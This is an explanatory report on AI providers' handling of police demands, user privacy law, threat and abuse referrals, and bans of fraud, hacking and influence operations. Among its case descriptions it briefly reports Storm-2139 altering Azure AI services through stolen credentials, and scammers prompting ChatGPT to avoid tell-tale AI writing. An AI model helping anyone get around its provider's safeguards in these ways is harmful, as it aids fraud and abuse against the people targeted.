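Federal investigators seem to agree with her. The agent who applied for the Maine warrant cited the Act as the court's authority to issue it. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused his template for email warrants without thinking about whether ChatGPT was different.

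A stronger objection is that chats may fall outside the Act's protections. The Act protects content on a storage or processing service only if the provider isn't authorized to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. AI providers may train models on users' chats, and a court could decide that training is another purpose. The Act's separate rule for messaging services covers temporary and backup copies, and it is unclear whether a chat history that the user opens every day is either. Courts have dealt with similar problems before. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) describes a California ruling that the Act protected private messages on Facebook and MySpace, under one rule if they were unopened and the other if they were opened.

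Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a 2026 conference panel thought the Act probably covered many chatbots, but acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. As of mid-2026, no reported decision had settled the question. Judge Corley's ruling of December 3, 2026, on the Tumbler Ridge chat logs did not settle it either, because she held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied.

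If the Act does not cover chatbots, police would not need a warrant under it to read someone's chats. They could try a subpoena, and the user would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant, so the company would probably still insist on one and go to court if police refused to get it. Grok users have less assurance because xAI, now SpaceXSI, has a looser policy.

Prosecutors would also lose two powers that the Act provides. The first is that a court can demand records from a provider elsewhere in the country, whereas an ordinary federal warrant generally reaches only property in the judge's own district. That is how a court in Maine could order a California company to produce a spreadsheet. The second is the power to make a provider preserve an account while police apply for a warrant.

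Whether the Act covers ChatGPT might matter most in civil cases. The Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so if it covers ChatGPT, a divorce lawyer can't use one to get a spouse's chats from OpenAI. If it doesn't, the lawyer could try. Either way, the lawyer can demand the chats from the spouse, who can log in and download them.

Even if courts decide that the Act applies, it won't help most defendants keep evidence out of a trial, because it doesn't provide for excluding evidence that police obtained by violating it. Defendants generally have to rely on the Constitution to get such evidence excluded.

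### The Fourth Amendment after Chatrie

The government's main constitutional argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a company. The Supreme Court weakened that argument on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which seeks a company's data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous data on phones within 150 meters and eventually three names, including Okello Chatrie's, along with about two hours of his movements.

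The court ruled 6 to 3 that obtaining this data was a search. Chatrie had switched on Google's location tracking himself, but the majority held that he had not shared his movements with Google in the sense of wanting anyone there to see or use them. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the opinion also describes emails, documents, photographs and calendars on a company's servers as private materials.

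A chat history would fit easily on that list. But *Chatrie* was about location, and Suarez and Mieczkowski warn defense lawyers not to rely on it alone. They recommend pairing it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that police need a warrant for emails stored by a provider. Users entrust prompts to a company much as they do emails, and prompts are often more revealing than emails or searches because people use them to reason aloud.

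The argument that users reasonably expect privacy is persuasive for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. It may be weaker when a user connects the chatbot to outside tools, because more companies can then see the data. Lawyers on a conference panel thought this could make a reasonable expectation of privacy harder to show.

For a known suspect, though, *Chatrie* may change little in practice. The FBI got a warrant for the Grok prompts months before the ruling, and OpenAI already required one. The decision matters more as a fallback if the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots.

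The Supreme Court sent the geofence case back without deciding whether the warrant was valid, so the law on reverse warrants remains unsettled. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that they could not, because such a warrant lets officers search everyone's data before they suspect anyone.

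Courts also disagree about search terms. Colorado's supreme court recognized a privacy interest in Google searches in 2023, but Pennsylvania's ruled in 2025 that police needed no warrant to find out who had searched for particular words. In its advisory *Chatrie v. United States*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) urges lawyers to challenge rulings like Pennsylvania's and to make the same argument about AI prompts. NACDL litigated the *Chatrie* case, so it has a stake in a broad reading of it.

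A reverse warrant for prompts, like the one in Maine, could be narrower than one for search terms, because a long prompt is more distinctive than two or three words. But police could also ask OpenAI to identify everyone who had asked how to make a pipe bomb, which would include novelists, worried parents and students. That demand would not meet OpenAI's policy, which requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn notes that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt and a reply, it can probably also list every account that entered a given prompt.

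Google's experience suggests that such demands can spread quickly. After it began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google also fought a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports that Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" and warned that it would expose innocent people to scrutiny over political searches.

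Google stopped keeping location histories on its own servers, so police can no longer get them from the company with a geofence warrant. An AI provider would find it harder to do the same. If OpenAI couldn't read its users' chats, it couldn't answer a reverse warrant, but it also couldn't review past conversations for the abuse material or threats that lead to referrals.

### Can a user claim privilege?

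Some defendants have argued that their chats are confidential because they were preparing a legal defense. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, rejected this argument in *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026. The FBI did not need Anthropic's help to get the defendant's exchanges with Claude, because agents had searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording them, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

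Rakoff accepted much of the defendant's account. According to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026), the defendant had discussed his case with Claude in anticipation of litigation, included information from his lawyers, and later gave the documents to them. But Rakoff rejected attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with an attorney, because Claude isn't one. He also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

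A court can treat prompts differently when a lawyer writes them. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge in California protected prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT, because the wording revealed the lawyers' thinking. The plaintiffs still had to disclose the prompts they had relied on in their complaint. A defendant who wants to research a case with a chatbot would therefore be safer having a lawyer do it.

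In a second Manhattan case, the government demanded a defendant's ChatGPT records from OpenAI itself. In June 2026, lawyers for the defendant, Kim, who was charged with securities fraud, asked a judge to block the demand. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal privileged material. Inner City Press (2026) calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge's order refers to a warrant. She told OpenAI not to respond while she considered the motion, then refused to block the warrant. She did not rule on the privilege argument, which Kim can still raise over particular items.

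*Heppner* could also affect the Fourth Amendment debate. In *Kim*, prosecutors argued that a chatbot user has no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and Suarez and Mieczkowski write that Rakoff had reached the same conclusion. Prosecutors may use that conclusion to argue that chats are not private from the police either. This would stretch the ruling, because privilege covers only a few special relationships, and the Fourth Amendment also protects private writing, such as a diary, that involves no such relationship.

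### How often governments ask

The table uses OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the first half of 2024, its later reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026. Brackets show the number of requests for which OpenAI disclosed data.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
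| January to June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 | 37 |
| July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 71 |
| January to June 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | 309 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose 21-fold in two years and more than doubled between the last two periods. Pfefferkorn had predicted a rise like this when the Maine warrant became public, because investigators copy each other once they learn that a company has useful data and will hand it over. ChatGPT's growing number of users must also have contributed. Some of the rise probably comes from OpenAI's own referrals, since police who receive a few alarming messages may then seek the rest of the account's records.

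Even so, the number of requests is small. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC about 200 reports for every non-content request it received. Police may seldom need to ask OpenAI for data, because a good CyberTip already includes the user's email and IP addresses, and the next subpoena goes to the internet provider. Many of the reports also concern users abroad, where police may find it hard to make a demand that OpenAI will accept.

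In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 65 percent of non-content requests, 83 percent of content requests and 10 percent of emergency requests. The rate for content is probably high because those requests require a warrant, so a judge has already checked them. Non-content requests often come without a judge's review, and police may also send OpenAI an email address that doesn't match any account.

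The low disclosure rate for emergency requests is harder to explain. Some requests may not have explained why police couldn't wait for legal process and how the data would avert the danger, as OpenAI requires. OpenAI also has reason to be careful, because criminals sometimes pose as police and send technology companies fake emergency requests to get data. But with only ten requests, a few unusual cases could account for the low rate. The number of disclosures from the 28 requests in early 2026 would be more informative.

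Anthropic receives far fewer government requests for user data than OpenAI. It reported none for the first half of 2025. For the second half, its *Government Requests Report* lists two requests for content, 20 for non-content data and no emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both content requests and seven of the non-content requests. OpenAI's total for the same six months was 14 times as high, which may mostly reflect the size of ChatGPT's audience.

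Anthropic also counts preservation requests, which OpenAI's reports leave out. It received seven, covering 29 accounts, while its two content requests covered eight accounts. Some of those 29 accounts may have become the subject of warrants in 2026, but it was too early to tell in July, when Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) still listed the late-2025 report as its latest.

### Telling the user, and saying no

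Kim's lawyers knew about the warrant, so they could contest it before OpenAI answered it. People usually can't contest a police search of their home before it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users of government demands unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. If a court imposes a gag order, OpenAI promises to tell the user after the order expires. It may also notify a user when police only ask it to preserve data.

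Notice to users matters most for subpoenas, because often no judge has reviewed them. EFF, a digital rights group, lists subpoenas that the Department of Homeland Security has sent to technology companies since 2025, many of them for the names behind accounts that criticized or documented immigration enforcement. The department withdrew several after users went to court, including one to Meta about six accounts in Southern California. In other cases the company had already handed over the data. The list, which EFF describes as incomplete, includes no AI chatbot provider, but an agency could also subpoena a ChatGPT user's name, which is non-content data.

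A provider can also object to a demand itself. OpenAI requires a demand to name the officer responsible, describe the records specifically, identify the account and give a time period. It also requires demands to be consistent with international human rights principles, which could give it grounds to resist a demand from a foreign government pursuing a dissident. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad, vague or legally deficient, and it encourages agencies to ask the customer directly where possible.

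It is unclear how often Anthropic or OpenAI has fought a demand. Anthropic disclosed nothing in response to 13 of its 20 non-content requests in late 2025, and OpenAI disclosed nothing for 78 of its 224. Those cases could include refusals, withdrawn requests and searches that found no matching account, but neither company reports these separately.

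## Bans and shared intelligence in fraud, hacking and influence cases

No US law requires an AI provider to report a user who runs scams, breaks into computers or spreads propaganda. The emergency exception seldom applies, because it covers death or serious injury, not financial loss. Providers usually close the accounts, share some of what they learned with other companies or governments, and publish a report that refers to the suspects by nickname.

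AI providers often share indicators, which are technical traces of an operation, such as the address of a fake website or the fingerprint of a malicious program. Indicators help other companies block the operation but rarely give police a suspect's name.

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a provider can share a scammer's account information with another company more freely than with the police. The Act's exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property is hard to apply when the victims have no connection to the provider. Hacking was easier to report in 2025 because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies give the government technical indicators of an attack even if other laws would have prohibited it. That law did not cover romance scams or propaganda.

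### Three cases from OpenAI's February 2026 report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations. OpenAI banned accounts in all seven, and the report does not mention any of the users being arrested or charged.

In the first, a network very likely in Cambodia advertised a fictitious dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app. There, scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI estimates that the network was defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it relied mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify their figures. Some users were open about their work, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

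The scammers also had ChatGPT write status reports that identified each victim and estimated how much more money they could take from that person. OpenAI therefore had information that could have helped police warn people before they paid again. OpenAI does not say whether it passed this information on, only that it is dedicated to working with industry peers and authorities.

The second network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses for a fee, and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. OpenAI banned the accounts and used the same general language about authorities. The FBI had issued a public warning about the scam, as had at least one of the impersonated law firms. Victims' complaints could have prompted the FBI's warning, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI made a referral.

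In the third case, OpenAI linked the user of one account to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, used largely against critics of the Chinese government.

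According to one of these reports, Chinese operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. Impersonating a federal officer is a crime, so the FBI would have had good reason to want this conversation. OpenAI does not say whether it told the FBI or the Japanese government before publishing.

OpenAI was somewhat more specific in July, in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Following a lead from WhatsApp, it banned accounts linked to another Cambodian network, then shared indicators with other companies and "relevant authorities". It did not name the authorities or report what they did. The users had also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, so some of the scammers may have been trafficking victims. If reviewers believed that someone was being held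 and was in danger of serious injury, the emergency exception could apply after all, and OpenAI would be seeking a rescue as well as reporting a suspected crime.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to find similar activity, and shared technical indicators with the authorities, but no arrest has become public.

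Anthropic also found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large US companies, and shared its findings with the authorities. In a third case, it banned someone who was selling ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Anthropic wrote only that it had "alerted our partners", which may or may not include the police.

Anthropic disclosed the espionage case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed attacks on about 30 organizations, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A few of the attacks succeeded. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities. The notifications may have been the most useful step, because an organization can change its passwords long before a prosecutor can identify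 the attacker. Anthropic mentions no charges.

Anthropic's next major collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not define the phrase. It knew many of the suspects only by an alias or the language they typed in. But in one espionage case, it identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. It banned the accounts and reports no arrests in that case.

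Outsiders sometimes find misuse before the provider does. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), the security company Gambit reported that an unknown Claude user had stolen 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies over about a month. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. But Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute said they had found no sign of a breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached. Such denials would make it hard for prosecutors to bring a case.

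### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that its members used customers' stolen credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Banning the accounts would have been a poor remedy because they belonged to legitimate customers.

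Microsoft also filed a civil suit, and the court let it seize a website that the group depended on. The company says the initial filing helped it learn more about the operation. Members began blaming one another, and several people who seemed to belong to the group emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Some members posted the lawyers' personal information online.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was "preparing criminal referrals" to US and foreign law enforcement, but did not say it had sent them. No criminal charge has become public.

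Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against cybercrime, mentions the seizure in its Storm-2139 entry but no arrests. The list does report arrests in Nigeria three months after Microsoft moved against a seller of phishing kits, which are tools for stealing passwords with fake login pages. An Egyptian court sentenced members of another such group to two to three years in prison, 15 months after Microsoft's action. Microsoft likes to publicize arrests, so it would probably have added any it knew of in the Storm-2139 case. The lack of reported arrests is most puzzling for the two Americans, whom US police could easily reach. Prosecutors may have declined the case or may still be working on it under seal.

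The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) describes a civil suit that Google filed in June, working with the FBI and phone companies, against a network that allegedly used Gemini to defraud Americans. Google wanted a court order that would let companies and police take down the network's websites or freeze its accounts. A civil court can't send scammers to prison, but such an order can stop a fraud even when no one is in custody, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

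### Why charges are rare or hard to see

Most of the suspects in these cases seem to live outside the United States. US prosecutors can charge them but need another government's help to arrest them, and China and Russia do not extradite their own citizens. In 2023, the Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a harassment campaign much like the one in OpenAI's February report. All of the officers were still at large when the department announced the charges.

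Local police are unlikely to help if the suspect works for the state. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a consultant for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile phone data. Malian police have no obvious reason to arrest someone for doing what the government hired them to do, and the work may not be a crime there.

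False identities make it harder to work out whom to charge. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The provider's records then identify the customer whose key was stolen. Police would have to trace the hacker through other companies' records, using either the same kind of legal demands that American police make for chatbot logs or slower requests to foreign governments.

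A fraud also leaves evidence with several companies. In the Indonesian romance scam, a social media company had the advertisements, Telegram had many of the conversations, and banks or payment services had the transfers. OpenAI could see the scammers' scripts and their boasts about earnings, but prosecutors would also want evidence of a victim and a payment to prove fraud.

Police also have many other fraud cases to investigate. According to The Decoder, the FBI put cybercrime losses in 2025 at roughly $21 billion and tied $893 million of that to AI. A network whose victims are mostly Indonesian is unlikely to be a high priority for American prosecutors.

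Finally, some charges may not be public yet, because prosecutors often keep a case sealed until they have the suspect, and extradition takes time. iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign* describes a case with no known connection to a chatbot, in which Thai police arrested the suspect in November 2025 and he first appeared in a US court in June 2026. An indicator from an AI provider could also help an investigation without appearing in the public charges. The lack of known arrests is therefore good evidence that convictions are uncommon, but weaker evidence that police ignored what the companies sent.

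Arrests are easier when police in the suspects' own region lead the investigation. In March 2026, Meta joined an operation in Bangkok led by Thai and US law enforcement. Thai police made 21 arrests, and Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts with help from information the police shared (Meta, 2026). Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) adds that Meta gave data about suspicious activity in return. Neither source mentions a tip from an AI provider, but OpenAI and Anthropic could contribute to operations like this.

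### Do bans just move offenders elsewhere?

The Takaichi campaign is the clearest evidence that they do. ChatGPT refused to help, and the operators apparently went ahead anyway. The user's reports also described teams running open-weight models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. Anyone can download such a model, and no provider can then see the prompts or close an account.

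In June 2026 OpenAI banned another group of accounts, which it traced to a private Chinese company working for provincial authorities. According to The Decoder, the accounts' users had attacked Li Ying, a dissident whom the user in the February report had also described as a target. The two groups may be unrelated, but the earlier ban did not end the harassment.

Displacement to other services probably matters less when the banned user has few skills. Anthropic judged that the ransomware seller could not have built working malware without Claude, so losing the account should have set him back, at least until he found another model that was good enough. This protection will weaken as free models improve.

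A ban can also deprive investigators of information. The user in the Takaichi case still had an account and came back with a status report, which is the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. If it had banned the user after the first request, it might never have known. Police may likewise prefer to watch a suspect for a while, but a provider that waits is helping a fraud continue, and the victims could fairly complain.

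Sharing indicators can help other companies act against parts of an operation that an AI provider's ban cannot reach. It can also help the provider: a lead from WhatsApp allowed OpenAI to find the Cambodian network, and one from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of a pro-Russian operation in Africa. Social media companies reportedly removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, and the campaign's surviving YouTube videos had single-digit view counts. The removals may have had nothing to do with OpenAI, but they show why a social media company can do more damage to an influence campaign than a chatbot company can, since operators can replace a model much more easily than an audience.

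The same is true of scams. In a separate post on scam operations, OpenAI writes that information it exchanged with Meta contributed to further enforcement. The post also describes scammers making up an excuse to give their victims after a large-scale takedown of the scammers' social media accounts. But offenders can learn from public reports too. OpenAI found scammers telling ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, possibly because they had read that these give away AI writing.

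Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own successes, and they publish little about how long the effects last. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Counting how many of those users returned or moved to another provider would be a better test of whether bans work. Sharing intelligence still seems worthwhile without that count, because it takes little effort, and blocking a payment account or warning a victim helps even if the scammer has already opened a new chat elsewhere.

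## How often a referral leads to charges

Few if any of AI providers' reports about fraud and hacking have led to a known arrest, but several about abuse images and threats have. The table compares the best-documented of these with two cases in which OpenAI decided against a referral and one that federal agents initiated. Most of the accusations are still unproven.

| Case | Route, and who decided | What police received | Time to police action | Outcome |
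|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apopka, Florida | Required report, OpenAI | A tip about abuse images a user had accessed | About three months from tip to arrest | Arrest on six counts |
| Bucks County, Pennsylvania | Required report, xAI | 37 files | About a week from tip to search | Felony charges |
| Parkland, Florida | Required report, xAI | 29 generated images | About two months from tip to arrest | Arrest on 11 counts, formal charges pending |
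| Nashville, Tennessee | Required reports, Google and then xAI | Up to 239 files | About five months from first tip to arrest | Charges |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | Threat referral, OpenAI | Two months of the user's messages | Arrest in the month of the referral | Guilty plea, eight years of probation |
| Lee County, Florida | Threat referral, Anthropic | Threats typed to Claude | Four days from first message to charge | Felony charge |
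| Espírito Santo, Brazil | Threat referral, OpenAI | The user's messages | Unknown | 54 days in custody, denies guilt |
| San Francisco | Threat referral, Anthropic | A claim to own a rifle, and a named target | Unknown | No arrest by early September 2026 |
| Tennessee student | Threat referral, OpenAI | Chats that resembled planning for a school shooting | Unknown | Unknown |
| Texas teenager | OpenAI decided against a referral | Nothing | None | No known violence |
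| Tumbler Ridge, Canada | OpenAI decided against a referral | Nothing until after the attack | None | Account ban, then eight killings |
| Maine warrant | Legal process, federal agents and a judge | Account records | Investigation open since 2019 | Conspiracy charge |

In each referral that ended in charges, police could connect the account to a person living where they could make an arrest. There was usually evidence outside the conversation too. An abuse image can be a crime in itself, and the woman in Palm Beach had saved the man's threats to her. Only the Lee County case has lacked such evidence so far, and no court is known to have tested that charge.

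This pattern is partly circular, because police can't arrest someone they can't name or reach. The cases that ended earlier are more informative. Amazon's reports identified no user, and the Cambodian scammers were beyond the reach of American police. San Francisco police had a suspect who was easy to find, but apparently no evidence beyond his message. OpenAI never referred the Tumbler Ridge user to police, although her case had nearly everything the successful referrals had, including a local police force that already knew her and had once taken guns from her home.

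### Arrests per CyberTipline report

No AI provider is known to publish how many of its referrals led to charges. xAI came closest by claiming at least 244 arrests in 2026, but it made that claim in a lawsuit, and calculating a rate would also require the number of people reported.

The best wider evidence is about the CyberTipline as a whole. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors and staff at NCMEC and technology companies. The paper puts the share of US reports that lead to an arrest at 5 to 7.6 percent.

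That range comes from two people's statements, not from a count of cases. A police officer gave the 7.6 percent figure in an interview, based on reports from 2023. The 5 percent figure comes from John Pizzuro, who used to command New Jersey's Internet Crimes Against Children task force and now runs Raven, an advocacy group. *Children are Not for Sale* (Pizzuro, 2023), his testimony to a House subcommittee, attributes it to data from "several" task forces without naming them. He repeated the figure to the Senate in February 2025 and blamed it on the poor information companies send (Pizzuro, 2025, *Children's safety in the Digital Era*). Both estimates leave out reports sent to federal agencies, which received more than twice as many as the task forces in 2023.

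Other counts allow a rough check. The New Jersey figures come from Pizzuro's 2023 testimony, and the Wisconsin figures come from WisPolitics' *AG Kaul, Wisconsin ICAC Task Force Highlight Safer Internet Day*. Indiana's tip count comes from GIANT FM's *ISP protect Hoosier kids from online predators*, and its arrest count comes from WIBC. The national arrest total comes from a description of the task force program in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's records (2025), and the national number of reports comes from Grossman and colleagues. The last column is calculated by division.

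| Task force | Reports | Arrests | Arrests per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2015 | 2,315 | 125 | 5.4 |
| New Jersey, 2019 | 8,000 | 420 | 5.3 |
| Wisconsin, 2022 | 7,039 | 310 | 4.4 |
| All US task forces, 2023 | 908,762 | More than 10,800 | 1.2 |
| Indiana, 2025 | 29,635 | Nearly 500 | 1.7 |

The national rate is far below 5 percent and probably below 1.2 percent, because the task forces' arrest total seems to include arrests from undercover operations and file-sharing investigations that didn't start with a CyberTip.

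The higher estimates may cover only reports that police investigated, not all those they received. Wisconsin's figure covers tips that its task force "investigated". Indiana had only about one investigation for every nine tips. Nationally, the task forces made about 6 arrests for every 100 investigations in fiscal 2023.

Reports have also grown faster than the number of officers who can follow them up. NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states in 2025. The task forces that investigate such reports made more than 12,600 arrests in fiscal 2024, according to *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, a page from OJJDP, the Justice Department office that funds them. If arrests stayed near that level in 2025, there was less than one arrest for every 100 reports. Federal funding for the program fell slightly, from $40.8 million in 2023 to $39.9 million in 2024.

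### Results in Europe

The UK's arrest rate is much higher. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility* (2026) reports that online platforms sent the agency more than 92,000 referrals in 2025, and that it and police forces make an average of 1,000 arrests a month. That is about 13 arrests a year for every 100 referrals, but some must have come from other leads. British police arrest almost as many people a year as all 61 American task forces, even though the UK has about a fifth of the US population. Federal agencies make further arrests in the US, but the contrast suggests that the arrest rate depends heavily on how many officers are available.

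An arrest also doesn't always lead to a charge. In one week in January 2026, British police arrested 252 people and charged 118 of them. If that week was typical, there were about six charges for every 100 referrals, though police may have charged some of the others later, after examining their devices.

In Germany, many reports never reach a local officer. According to BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), the federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 concerned conduct that is a crime there. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the federal police passed about 16,000 cases on to the German states.

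The BKA's president said that 75 percent of leads identify a suspect. If that rate applies to the 106,353 reports, about 80,000 of them identified a suspect, and police probably merged an average of roughly five reports about the same person into each case. That would help explain why there were far fewer cases than reports.

Convictions are even harder to trace. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected figures from EU countries, but only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that their conviction counts cover NCMEC reports alone. Sweden received 22,592 reports in 2023 and recorded 95 convictions, about one for every 240 reports. In 2024 it received 23,834 reports and recorded 14 convictions. Convictions may have fallen because Sweden counts only final judgments, and many cases may still have been in the courts.

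In 2023, Swedish police also ran a national operation to work through low-priority reports dating back to 2018, so convictions in a given year may have little to do with that year's reports. The Commission concluded that the available data could not establish a clear link between reports and convictions.

Danish police opened fewer cases in 2024 than in 2022, even though companies sent more reports. They opened 2,474 cases from 7,556 reports in 2022 and 2,097 from 10,918 in 2024, so the share of reports that led to a case fell from about one in three to one in five. Police may have been overwhelmed, but the later reports may also have been worse or more repetitive.

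### Why these rates don't carry over to AI providers

The American estimates cover only reports that reached a US task force. Most CyberTipline reports concern users in other countries, so the estimates can't be applied to an AI provider's worldwide total. They also mainly reflect social media, because Facebook and Instagram sent about 80 percent of reports from online platforms in 2023. Some of their users had shared an illegal image as a joke or to express outrage, which is probably less common with a chatbot.

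Unlike most social media companies, AI providers can also send police the user's prompts. Grossman and colleagues found that two reports, each about a single uploaded image, can look almost identical even when only one of the users is abusing a child. A chatbot user may have typed what they wanted to do with the image, which could help an officer decide whom to investigate first. This would tend to raise the arrest rate, as long as the provider includes the prompt in its report.

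Filing a separate report for each item, by contrast, lowers the rate per report. In 2024, Google found 1,824 abusive files on the services covered by the Commission's report and sent NCMEC 508 reports about 503 accounts, or about one report per account. OpenAI files about one report per item. If its reported users had as many abusive files each as the reported Google accounts, OpenAI's 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 would concern only about 35,000 people. If police arrested one in 20 of them, the arrest rate per report would be under 1.5 percent.

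The estimated arrest rate for xAI's reports depends heavily on assumptions like these. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. At that pace, it would have filed about 67,500 in the first half of 2026. If 9 percent of those concerned Americans, as for the CyberTipline as a whole, the 244 arrests would be about 4 percent of the US reports. If a third did, the rate would be about 1 percent. Some of the arrests may also have followed 2025 reports that xAI resubmitted with better information.

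### The arithmetic for threat referrals

CyberTipline rates are an even worse guide to how often threat referrals lead to charges. OpenAI's staff read the conversation and judge that someone may be in danger before they refer it, and police don't have to choose from a queue of thousands of similar reports.

OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times its earlier rate. Only two arrests, in Palm Beach and Brazil, are clearly known to have followed its threat referrals. The result of the Tennessee referral is not public.

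Both arrests also happened before the quarter in which OpenAI made the 200 referrals, so neither can have resulted from those referrals, although OpenAI cited both cases when it announced them. Police arrested the Florida man in May. Rijo reports that the Brazilian farmer left custody on August 13 after 54 days, which puts his arrest around June 20. No arrest from that quarter's referrals seems to be public.

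Some arrests are almost certainly missing from the public record. Prosecutors can keep a case sealed, and courts often keep records about minors confidential. Police may announce an arrest without mentioning a chatbot. The referral may also have gone to a country whose local news gets little attention abroad.

Publicity can also make referrals look more successful than they are, since companies choose which cases to mention. When two companies report the same man, as Google and xAI did in Nashville, each can credit its own report for his arrest. Journalists may credit an AI provider with a tip that came from somewhere else.

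OpenAI's threat referrals therefore probably lead to an arrest more often than the public cases suggest, but probably well under half the time, because local reporters would probably notice a hundred arrests a quarter that began with ChatGPT. The share that leads to charges would be lower still. No public information supports a more precise estimate.

### Are charges the right measure?

A federal employee told Grossman and colleagues that "not all tips need to lead to prosecution" and compared the CyberTipline to the 911 emergency number, which isn't judged by the share of calls that end in a conviction. One task force officer estimated that 3.8 percent of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or to contact a child who was being blackmailed with sexual images. In the UK, the National Crime Agency and police protect about 1,200 children a month, more than the number of suspects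 they arrest.

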